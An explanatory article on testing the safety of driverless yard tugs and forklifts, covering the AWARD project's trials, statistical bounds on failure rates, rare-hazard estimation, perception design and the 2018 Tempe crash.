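None of the Kamag's sensors detected a pallet 14.4 cm high in the lane, so the vehicle did not react to it. It made an emergency stop for an object 44 cm high and a gentle stop for one 60 cm high. Stray pallets are common in yards. A person who has fallen could also be lower than 44 cm, but none of the listed scenarios includes someone lying on the ground. In moderate and heavy rain, the Kamag braked too hard and too often to perform satisfactorily. The exception was reversing into a parking space, because the rear sensors were better sheltered. The team later traced the problem to a missing rain filter in the software.

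The EZTug detected objects 32 and 43 cm high when they were close enough to require an emergency stop, but not from further away, when it should have begun to slow down. It stopped gently for an object 78 cm high. At the roundabout, it did not detect vehicles approaching from the side, and the testers suspected other blind spots. In moderate rain, it slowed to about 10 km/h and kept going. In heavy rain, it made so many emergency stops that the team could not test any of the scenarios.

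The EZTow was the closest to a finished product, and it completed all its scenarios satisfactorily. But a person could approach its sides at certain angles without being in view of any sensor, which could be dangerous when the vehicle turns or sets off. In heavy rain, water collected near its laser scanners faster than it drained away, and the vehicle could not operate.

The forklift was the newest of the four machines and relied on a single stereo camera to detect obstacles. It missed objects 29 and 39 cm high. It had no slowdown zone, so it kept its speed until something entered its critical zone and then braked abruptly. It hit or nearly hit pedestrian dummies a couple of times when they approached from the side. Kivikangas and colleagues add that workers nearby may not know whether the forklift has detected them until it is close, and that even an alert safety operator would find such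 situations hard to control. The forklift coped better with rain than the other machines. Its rain filter worked reasonably well, although drops still reached the lens.

Hashimy and colleagues later described the forklift's safety performance at the same track as exceptional because it had stopped accurately for obstacles taller than 50 cm, even in moderate to heavy rain. This is consistent with the forklift missing a 39 cm object, but a yard manager who read only the later description would not know to keep low objects out of its way.

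### The simulated pedestrian

EasyMile also simulated some scenarios that were too dangerous or difficult to arrange on the track, but only for the EZTow. It used its own simulator, with the same driving software as in the real vehicle. In one simulation, a pedestrian starts 3 m from the road and comes out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h. The engineers varied how far away the EZTow was when the pedestrian began to move.

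Without a trailer, the EZTow hit the pedestrian from 7.5 m or less and stopped in time from 10 m or more. With a fully loaded trailer, it needed more distance to brake and still hit the pedestrian from 10 m. The engineers list only one longer distance for the loaded trailer, 20 m, so the shortest distance from which it can stop in time is presumably between 10 m and 20 m.

The pedestrian covers the 3 m in about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 15 km/h, the EZTow's speed on the track, covers about 4.5 m. For part of that time, the pedestrian is outside the area the software responds to, which is the vehicle's path plus a 1.2 m strip on each side. Kivikangas and colleagues describe 10 km/h as very fast for a pedestrian. None of the listed simulations includes a cyclist, for whom that speed would be slow.

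In another simulation, the EZTow was turning right with a loaded trailer while a pedestrian crossed diagonally, starting when the vehicle was 2.5 m away. On a dry road and in 20 mm of rain an hour, the EZTow hit the pedestrian. In snow and in 100 mm of rain an hour, it stopped in time, because the weather had disturbed its sensors so much that it was already driving slowly. Engineers who assumed the harshest weather was the worst case and simulated only that would have missed the collision.

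The simulator also left out the sensor housings, so water could not collect around the sensors. The simulated EZTow could still drive, very slowly, in 100 mm of rain an hour, but the real one could not operate in heavy rain. In the previous section's terms, this is a deductive gap, because the simulator's designers had assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the shape of the housing did not matter.

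### Runners and cyclists left to the safety driver

All four vehicles ran with object tracking switched off because it was not yet reliable enough for long operations. Without tracking, the software can detect an object inside a monitored zone, but it cannot detect that someone outside the zone is approaching fast and will cross the vehicle's path. The faster the person moves, the less time the vehicle has to brake once they enter the zone.

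Kivikangas and colleagues therefore advise safety drivers to be especially alert to runners and cyclists, who may approach quickly from either side. They add that the vehicle might not be at fault in an accident with one of them. So the assessment covers cyclists, but relies on the safety driver to watch for them.

This is reasonable advice for a trial, because people can generally anticipate a dangerous situation earlier than these vehicles could. A safety driver who sees a cyclist heading for a gap between trailers can brake before the cyclist is near the vehicle's zone. The EZTow reacted faster once an obstacle appeared in its zone, beginning to slow after about 0.3 seconds, while an average person needs about one second to react. Once the operator removes the driver, another safeguard has to replace this advice.

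According to CORDIS, the EU's information service for research projects, the assessment was to end in acceptance, rejection or conditional acceptance. The outcome amounts to conditional acceptance, as Kivikangas and colleagues found the performance of all four vehicles satisfactory and cleared them for further tests under human supervision. If the developers could not easily fix a problem before those tests, the site had to manage it through infrastructure, access control or instructions to the safety operator.

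The campaign was worth the effort for that limited purpose. The team found blind spots and an undetected pallet in a place where a failure could damage only dummies and boxes. It also discovered the water problem, which no simulation would have revealed, and published the failures along with the successes. However, the team devised every test scenario in advance, so the tests do not provide the evidence about unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 also requires.

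### The field trials and what came after

The field trials ended before the assessment appeared in late May 2024. Hashimy and colleagues published the results that July and reported no accidents in automated mode. The automated driving totaled only dozens of hours, and people were ready to intervene.

At the Rotterdam port terminal, safety drivers switched the EZTug to manual mode 90 times in 506 minutes, or about once every 5.6 minutes. At one busy intersection, they made eye contact with other drivers and sometimes waved to show who should go first. Hashimy and colleagues see this as a fundamental problem in heavy mixed traffic.

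The main safety concern in the port was that other drivers kept overtaking the slow EZTug. At Oslo airport, drivers overtook the EZTow and often cut in too closely. The track tests had not prepared the team well for this. The EZTug's list of scenarios did not include overtaking, and in the EZTow's test, a car passed the vehicle while it was standing still. The team had skipped the overtaking scenario for the Kamag because it seemed unlikely to happen often.

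During the summer trials in Oslo, the EZTow made 306 safety stops in 36 hours of automated driving, 70 of them with no obstacle present. There were no near misses. In the winter trials, snow built up on the sensors, and heavy snowfall forced the operators to drive manually. The simulations had predicted only slight disturbances from snow.

The Kamag had no rain filter during its trials in Austria. Leaves and other small debris set off its emergency brakes, and it stopped up to 11 times as often as human drivers on the same route. Hashimy and colleagues warn that its unexpected stops in rain could have led to near misses with vehicles behind it. They also list its failure to detect the 14.4 cm pallet as an unsolved problem.

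The forklift changed the most. Its developers added a laser scanner with a wider field of view and enlarged the zone in which the truck slows down. Hashimy and colleagues think the scanner has probably solved the problem of undetected metal fences. They still want better monitoring all around the truck, so that it slows down whenever someone comes near. Object tracking for the EasyMile vehicles was still in development.

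The project also fitted a system that lets a person drive a vehicle remotely. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* presents it as a way to handle any "edge case" on the road. Remote driving can help when a vehicle has stopped and cannot continue. It would not have helped the simulated pedestrian, who reached the road in about a second, too quickly for a remote operator to understand the situation and take over.

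The EZTow has since gone into commercial use. CORDIS's *All-weather sensors see driverless freight vehicles roll out at airports* mentions Singapore Changi and Narita airports, a BMW plant in Dingolfing and a Daimler truck plant in Wörth. Magali Cottevieille of EasyMile, the project's coordinator, says there that companies should prioritize private sites for now because of difficulties with public road regulations. The AWARD assessment covered prototypes with someone ready to take over, so it cannot justify running a later version without a driver. A factory that buys a later version needs test results for that version, and if its employees cycle across the yard, those tests should include a cyclist.

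## What a clean test record can and cannot show

The AWARD team ran each of its track scenarios about 20 times. If a tug stops for the dummy in all 20 runs, it may be flawless, or it may fail in one run out of ten and have been lucky. Statistics can put an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, but only under assumptions that can easily be false in a yard.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the tug fails in a single run, and assume that the runs are independent, so the result of one run does not change the chances in the next. The probability of one clean run is 1 − p, and the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a bound at 95% confidence, an engineer looks for the value of p at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

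(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 20 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the tug's failure rate, p, is about 14%. The engineer can reject a failure rate above about one in seven, but can't claim much more. A tug that hits one dummy in ten on average would still get through 20 runs without a hit about 12% of the time. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean runs. When the number of clean runs, n, is large, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

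The same formula works for miles. Venti published no injury count with its 500,000 miles, but if its trucks seriously injured nobody, the upper bound would be 3/500,000, or 6 serious injuries per million miles. If the trucks averaged 10 km/h, they drove for about 80,000 hours, and the record would be compatible with a rate as high as one serious injury every 27,000 hours, which is about 13 years of work for a human driver at 2,000 hours a year. Few site managers would accept that rate from their drivers. The trucks may be far safer than that, but half a million miles without a serious injury would not be enough to show it.

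Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% describes the test. If the failure rate were above the bound, a clean record would come up at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this tug's failure rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what one believed about the tug before the test. Suppose half of all tugs on the market never fail and the other half fail in one run out of ten. After 20 clean runs, the chance that a buyer has one of the bad ones drops from 50% to 11%. If nine tugs in ten were bad, the same record would lower the chance from 90% to only 52%.

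Usually nobody knows such proportions, so Zhao and colleagues let assessors state only what they can defend, for example that they are 80% confident that the failure rate is below some target. Their method then uses whichever starting belief fits that statement and gives the least favourable result. Strong evidence from before the test helps a manufacturer whose tug has a simple, well-verified stopping system, because it can shorten the record an assessor needs, but some targets remain out of reach.

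### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

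Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone. Less driving is needed to assess the rate of more frequent events. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and a few million miles without any injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. The hypothetical Venti record cannot show even this, because its upper bound of 6 serious injuries per million miles is nearly eight times the American road figure, although comparing serious injuries in a yard with reported injuries on a road is rough.

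The required test distance depends heavily on the benchmark. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used epidemiological methods and a different target for fatal crashes, and found that millions of miles would be enough in California, the United States as a whole and China. Sweden would need 1.9 billion miles, because its drivers already have so few fatal crashes. A yard operator has trouble choosing a benchmark, because the Health and Safety Executive's figure of about 50 British deaths is per year, not per mile or per hour of driving.

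Road fleets have since covered distances that looked impossible in 2016. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026. But Waymo had to put its cars into service to collect those miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among system-safety engineers, notes that accident statistics show in retrospect that most large airliners are safe, but the certifying authority has to decide in advance whether a new type will be. A manager considering a new model of tug has the same problem.

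### Estimating what has not turned up yet

The same yard log can also help to estimate how often the tug will meet something new. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the types of encounter that occur exactly once in the log. If there are N₁ such types among n encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a type not yet in the log is about N₁/n.

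An encounter whose type appears only once in the log would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest of the log. There are N₁ such encounters out of n, so the share of past encounters that would have been surprises is N₁/n. That share estimates the chance that the next encounter will be a surprise.

In an invented log of 10,000 encounters between a tug and other things in the yard, most are walkers crossing the lane and forklifts reversing. Twelve types occur only once each, including a worker riding a pallet truck and a cyclist carrying a ladder. Dividing 12 by 10,000 gives an estimated 0.12% chance that the next encounter will be of a type not yet in the log. At 200 encounters a day, the tug would meet a new type about every four days.

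If the tug hurt nobody in the 50 days the log covers, the zero-failure bound is 3 injuries in 10,000 encounters, which still allows one injury every 17 days. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't tighten this bound, because most new types will be harmless, like a loose tarpaulin. But the manager can conclude from it that the tug has not yet encountered everything in the yard. If the tug can't safely handle one new type in twenty, it will encounter a dangerous one about every twelve weeks.

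The estimate depends on how finely people divide the encounters. If "cyclist" is a single type, it will soon have many examples. If they divide cyclists by speed and by what they carry, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show a related effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from motion sensors worn by two people. They started with 14 activities, such as walking, then split them by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement, giving 44 types and then 78. With each split, a larger share of the data fell into types with too few examples. Under a still finer division, about 95% of the data was in types with fewer than five examples.

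These figures are not about vehicles. Pal and colleagues also calculated them from observed frequencies, which give a probability of zero to anything unobserved, so they describe thinly covered types rather than unseen ones. The choice of categories still matters for a yard, and it is sensible to separate two types whenever the difference could change what the tug does. People should do the sorting, because if the tug's own software labels the worker on the pallet truck as a walker, the log will contain one more walker and no new type.

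### Many rare dangers together

If a yard has 500 dangers that each turn up once in ten years, one of them will turn up almost every week on average, even though each alone hardly seems worth a test.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses two imaginary cars to show how rare kinds of surprise limit what testing can achieve. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, both cars have met about 1,000 surprises. The first has met every kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers have fixed them all. The second has met only 1% of the kinds. Even if its engineers fix every fault they found, the distance between surprises grows only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

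Both cars had the same accident rate before the fixes, so the engineers could not have told from the rate alone which car they had. They could have told by counting the surprises that occurred only once. The first car would have had practically none, and the second about 990 out of 1,000. By the Good–Turing estimate, the second car's next surprise would almost certainly be new as well.

A distribution has a heavy tail when very many rare kinds of event together account for much of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that the usual cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work if the tail is heavy. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more than anyone can afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards is favourable.

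Both warnings are conditional, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A gate and a speed limit presumably keep many rare dangers out of a yard. Much of the trouble in AWARD's field trials came from ordinary causes, such as overtaking drivers, leaves and snow, which a few more weeks of testing in the right season would have revealed. Early testing is worthwhile whether or not the tail is heavy, because it removes the common faults. A heavy tail matters later, when new faults keep appearing one at a time and a manager has to decide whether the tug is ready to run without a safety driver.

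### When an old record no longer counts

Both calculations assume that the encounters are independent, that the yard and the software stay the same, and that somebody notices every failure, but none of these assumptions is quite true in practice.

Twenty runs with one dummy on one afternoon share the same light, surface and approach. If they come in four groups of five, and the runs in each group succeed or fail together, the engineer has only four independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 14% to 53%. Long logs have the same weakness, because a tug that detects the same walker in 300 successive camera images has passed only one test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence as "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions of driving software.

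A record from one site may not carry over to another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* lists 648 crash reports involving Waymo cars between June 2025 and April 2026. Dividing them by the estimated miles gives about 3 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7 in both San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 10 in Austin. The Austin figure may be too high, because the estimate divides miles among cities by their share since service began, and Austin was added late. Even without Austin, Waymo's rate in the two California cities is more than double its rate in Phoenix. Two yards could differ at least as much, for instance if only one has a canteen on the tug's route.

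A clean test record from one season may not hold for the next, even if the tug stays in the same yard. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that stays in one city, where evidence from autumn and winter does not automatically represent spring and summer. If an assessor has good reasons to believe that the new season is no worse than the old one, the paper's method can combine the old record with new evidence, so that less new evidence is needed. In a yard, that belief could easily be wrong, even when better light and drier ground make spring look safer. At Ludwigshafen, for example, the site management can ban two-wheelers in wintry conditions, so a clean winter record might include hardly any cyclists.

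Software changes are a harder problem because manufacturers make them on purpose. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and each version needs some road testing of its own. Read strictly, this means a team that fixes a fault must restart its test record from zero. Zhao and colleagues are less strict where a simple safety system that doesn't rely on machine learning prevents most accidents, because the overall failure rate may then stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. The maker of a tug with an unchanged protective zone could use this argument, but would need to check it after each update, because a version that drives faster or takes different routes will expose the protective zone to different situations.

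The last assumption is that the log records every failure correctly. If people notice only half of all failures, the true bound is twice as high as the calculated one. When a cyclist swerves around a tug that failed to brake, the tug's log may not show the failure. Stops are ambiguous too, because braking may have been unnecessary even if nobody got hurt. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, although the answer depends on the analysts' model. They also show why the kind of failure matters. Four failures logged without details could be four needless stops or four people the tug failed to detect. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to be cautious.

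### Choosing scenarios instead of waiting for them

Rare events take so long to occur that engineers prefer to create them. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* says that random testing may use almost all its test runs on safe, uninformative cases. It suggests steering simulations towards the rare cases, then correcting the results for this bias.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a cyclist riding out fast from between two trailers. At 200 encounters a day, the tug would take nearly seven years to meet 500 of these, whereas a simulator can produce them quickly. If the tug fails in 10 of the 500 simulated encounters, or 2%, this type of encounter would account for one failure in every 50,000 encounters overall. Simulation therefore saves years of testing, provided that the simulator is realistic and someone knows the one-in-1,000 frequency. But engineers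 can't simulate a type of encounter, or assign it a frequency, if they haven't identified it.

Koopman makes the same objection to simulators and closed test tracks, saying that they test only what people have thought of. This is slightly too harsh, because known conditions can interact in unexpected ways, as AWARD's simulated collision on a dry road showed. But the objection holds for conditions missing from the model, which Poddey and colleagues think can be found only by observing the real world. They also reject any fixed number of test miles as sufficient proof, because nobody can show that the miles represent an open context. In their view, statistics, simulation and observation have to support one another.

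### Filling in a grid

Testers use a situation coverage grid to make sure they do not forget any combination of the conditions they have listed. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, built one for a driverless vehicle that patrols two rooms of an indoor warehouse, joined by an automatic door. They chose four true-or-false factors, which make 16 situations: whether the vehicle is passing through the door, whether an obstacle is present, whether a human is present, and whether another robot is present.

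They then assigned probabilities to the changes from one situation to the next. When nothing is around, for instance, the vehicle has a 3% chance of meeting a human in the next step, a 5% chance of meeting a robot and a 1% chance of failing. From these numbers, a program calculated that the probability of a failure in fewer than ten steps ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, depending on the starting situation. It was highest when only another robot was nearby and lowest when an obstacle, a human and a robot were all present. The lowest result is odd, and the paper does not explain it. The example is best read as a demonstration of the method, since nobody would operate a vehicle that failed so often.

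Proma and colleagues assumed that four of the 16 situations had not come up in testing, and left them out of the calculation. In all four, the vehicle passes through the door with an obstacle in its path. The model therefore omits the risk from a blocked doorway, where a vehicle could easily trap someone. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can miss rare but critical situations in this way.

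The remaining 12 of the 16 situations amount to 75% coverage. If someone adds a fifth factor, such as whether the human is on a bicycle, the grid doubles to 32 situations and coverage drops to 38% at most, even though the vehicle and its tests haven't changed. A coverage figure measures how much of a particular list the testers have worked through. The grid only combines the factors on that list, so it can't identify a missing one. Engineers can still use it in a yard as a reminder to test listed conditions together.

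### Scenarios written by language models

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* derives a stricter requirement from ISO 21448, that generated scenarios should help shrink the set of unknown hazardous ones. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tried to do this with two language models running on a laptop. They tested a simulated robot in a round room, which had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. The first model wrote a layout of tiles and obstacles, the second criticised it, and the first revised it. The robot then attempted the layout 50 times. If it did badly, the program prompted for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompted for something different from the recent ones.

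Hodge and colleagues tested a robot on 512 obstacle layouts from language models and 512 from each of two random generators, with 25,600 runs per method. The robot completed 82.0% of the runs with 1 to 10 randomly placed obstacles and 79.6% of those with 5 to 10. It completed fewer runs and collided more often on the language models' layouts. One of the hardest of these had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, and the robot collided 144 times in 50 runs.

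Part of this advantage may come from crowding. The language models usually used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most that the rules allowed, while the random generators varied both numbers. A random generator that always used the maximum would have been a fairer comparison. The models' layouts also covered less of the room than the random ones because they tended to place obstacles along the eight main compass directions. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods together and acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage. The robot's success rate on these layouts also does not show how often it would fail in normal work, because the program searched for difficult layouts.

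The method found weaknesses that the developers can now fix. For example, the robot does not recognise when it is boxed in, and it sometimes pushes an obstacle out of the way. But every layout was a new arrangement of tiles and stationary obstacles. The format has no entry for a wet floor, and Hodge and colleagues leave moving hazards for future work, so a cyclist could not have appeared. The models sometimes broke the rules by placing more than 10 obstacles in the room, and the team plans to filter out such layouts as errors. A language model might well suggest a worker riding a pallet truck if someone asked it in plain words what else could happen in a yard. An engineer would then have to judge whether the suggestion was realistic and build the rider into the simulator before testing the tug.

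## How a machine perceives a moving object of a type it was not designed for

Even with well-chosen tests, a driverless tug will eventually encounter a type of moving object that its engineers did not anticipate. Its software must still use the sensor readings to decide whether to brake or drive on, and the result depends on how that software works. A protective zone reacts to any object without identifying it, a classifier assigns the object a name from a fixed list, and a tracker measures how the object moves. Many machines combine these designs, but their weaknesses are easier to see separately, so this section considers how each would respond to a cyclist riding out from between two parked trailers.

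### Protective zones

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the area ahead and measures the distance to the nearest reflecting surface in each direction. The software checks whether any of these distances falls inside the protective zone and outputs yes or no.

This design detects a worker riding a pallet truck as easily as one on foot, because the scanner needs only a reflection. But the tug does not react to a cyclist, however fast, until the cyclist enters the zone. If the zone extends 4 m, someone walking at 1.6 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to get from the edge of the zone to the tug, while a cyclist at 25 km/h takes less than 0.6 seconds. The tug responds to both in the same way, and whether it responds early enough depends on its stopping distance. Designers can enlarge the zone, but then it also includes parked trailers, and the tug stops when nobody is in danger.

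The zone also has to be where its designers think it is. Malm and colleagues say that a heavy load, a flat tyre, and sloping or bumpy ground can all raise or lower a scanner's field. A tilt of one degree raises the field by 7 cm at 4 m and by 35 cm at 20 m, so it could pass over someone lying on the ground. Scanners of the same kind can also interfere with one another.

### Classifiers with a fixed list

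A classifier takes in a camera image or a cloud of laser points. For each object it finds, it puts out a box, a type and a score. Its developers have trained it on labelled examples of the types on their list, and for each type i it calculates a number zᵢ, which is higher the more the object resembles those examples. A common formula, the softmax function, turns these numbers into shares:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

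Suppose the list consists of walker, cyclist and car, and a worker riding a pallet truck gets the numbers 4, 1 and 0. The formula gives 94% for walker, 5% for cyclist and 2% for car, after rounding. The shares must add up to 100% even though the right answer is not on the list, so the 94% means only that the rider looks much more like a walker than like a cyclist or a car. Software that uses this result may well treat the 94% as near certainty, unless the designers add a separate alarm for unfamiliar inputs.

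Many classifiers can also return "other", or no object at all. If a classifier returns nothing for an unfamiliar shape, the planning software receives no object to avoid, which is worse than receiving a wrong label.

Rare types also get less testing. KITTI's *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*, a long-established benchmark for road vehicles, has labels for eight classes but scores only cars and pedestrians, because the data contain too few examples of the others to evaluate them thoroughly. Its ranking therefore doesn't measure how well a program tracks cyclists.

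### Trackers that measure motion

To estimate an object's speed and direction, a tracker needs its successive positions but, in principle, not its type. Motional, a developer of driverless cars, describes the Kalman filter as one of the most popular methods. The filter predicts where the object should be at the next reading, compares this with the measured position and corrects its estimates. In simplified form, for an object with estimated position x and speed v, one step is:

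new x = (x + v·Δt) + 0.7·g

new v = v + 0.3·g/Δt

Δt is the time between readings, and g is the gap between the measured position and the predicted one, x + v·Δt. The factors 0.7 and 0.3 are illustrative. A real Kalman filter calculates them from how noisy the sensor is and how irregular the object's motion is assumed to be.

Suppose the cyclist comes out at 6 m/s, about 22 km/h, and the scanner takes ten readings a second. The tracker starts with a speed of zero, because a single position contains no information about motion. Over the next five readings, its estimates are 1.8, 3.6, 4.9, 5.6 and 5.9 m/s. The cyclist rides 3 m in the half second it takes the tracker to get close to the true speed. A factor larger than 0.3 would shorten this delay but make the estimate unstable. With a factor of 1, an error of 10 cm in a single position would change the estimated speed by 1 m/s.

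The trailers make this harder because the bicycle comes into view gradually, front wheel first. While it is emerging, the back edge of its visible part stays at the corner of the trailer, so the centre of that part moves at half the cyclist's speed. A tracker that follows this centre will underestimate the speed until the back wheel is clear, which takes 0.3 seconds for a bicycle 1.8 m long.

Motional reports that such trackers have failed after detection errors and when something blocked the view, because the filter relies only on the immediately preceding state. In Autoware, a widely used open-source package for driverless vehicles, the *multi_object_tracker* gives a track a default lifetime of one second. A cyclist at 6 m/s needs more than two seconds to pass behind a trailer 13 m long, so the software may have to start measuring again when the cyclist reappears. Autoware's radar tracker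 also waits by default for three measurements before it passes an object on.

Some newer trackers learn from recorded data instead. They may cope better with a blocked view, but they again depend on examples. If the recordings include no worker on a pallet truck, someone has to check how well the tracker follows one.

### How a wrong label reaches the brakes

In most driving software, the tracker uses the classifier's label to select a motion model, which describes how objects of that type are assumed to move. An error in the label therefore carries over into the predicted path and the machine's manoeuvre.

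In this example, a tug without a trailer is driving at 10 km/h along a wide yard road, and a cyclist is crossing the road at right angles at 5 m/s. The tug is 6 m from the point where their paths meet and the cyclist is 10 m from it, so both will get there in about two seconds. The table shows how a simple, invented design, in which the label overrides the measured motion, handles four possible labels.

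| Label | Assumed motion | Predicted path | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Straight on at 5 m/s | Reaches the tug's lane in 2 seconds | Brakes |
| Walker | Straight on at 1.6 m/s | Reaches the tug's lane in 6 seconds | Keeps its speed, to pass first |
| Car | Follows the lane it is in | Turns along the next lane and never crosses | Keeps its speed |
| Unknown | Stays where it is | Never reaches the tug's lane | Keeps its speed |

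The planner works correctly in every row, but in the last three it plans around an object that is not there and drives into the real one. A better design would keep the measured 5 m/s even when it labels the object a walker, so a wrong label would matter much less.

Published software shows how designers have handled this. Autoware has separate tracking models for walkers, cyclists, cars and unknown objects. It runs the walker and cyclist models at the same time so that it can switch between them without starting over. It estimates the speed of an unknown object but by default does not pass that speed on. If a worker on a pallet truck were classed as unknown, any component that relies on this output would therefore lack the worker's speed, the most important fact for it to have. One of Autoware's path predictors publishes predictions only for the labels its user has selected. If the user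 selects only vehicles and pedestrians, even a correctly labelled cyclist gets no predicted path. Another open-source predictor, listed in the robot software catalogue ROS Index, sends each object to a path generator for its type and treats cyclists as a mixture of vehicle and pedestrian.

At least one commercial yard vehicle uses this software. According to TIER IV, a Japanese driving-software company, the eve auto service began commercial operation in December 2022 with a vehicle that combines Autoware with an electric golf cart platform from Yamaha Motor. Its operator, eve autonomy, offers it for towing loads of up to 1,500 kg, and lists sites shared with trucks, cars, bicycles and pedestrians among the difficulties it set out to solve. The company may have changed Autoware's default settings, so the defaults are not evidence of a fault in the vehicle, but a buyer could ask about them.

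### The Tempe crash

A fatal accident on a public road in 2018 shows the whole chain failing. Investigators published a second-by-second account of what the car's software did, which is rare. However, the car was a prototype travelling faster than any yard allows, and its software is long out of date.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (72 km/h). A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where she crossed. The car hit and killed her at 39 mph (63 km/h). This account comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents.

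The car carried a lidar (a laser sensor that maps its surroundings), eight radars and eleven cameras, none of which failed. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away, and the software continued to detect her until the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
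| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from one position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a second reading, the software assigned her the typical goal of that type of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along the lane. Neither prediction allowed for her crossing the lane.

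Labeling her correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software would not have assigned her the goal of crossing. It could still have predicted a crossing from her measured motion if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one, even briefly.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, the woman had moved too far into the lane for the car to steer around her, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take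 over, although no alarm sounded when it began. After the delay, braking at the design limit of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the software was designed to slow the car gradually and sound an alarm, but not to brake hard to soften the impact.

The operator was watching a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. AWARD's safety drivers had the same role, and that safeguard also fails if they look away.

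Uber had foreseen that pedestrians might cross where they should not, but had not designed its software to account for this. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. Their training included motorised dummies that did the same.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no set priority for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

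### What changed after Tempe

Uber suspended testing on public roads the next day and resumed it in December 2018, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h) and two operators in each car. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. The engineers removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. They also changed the radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

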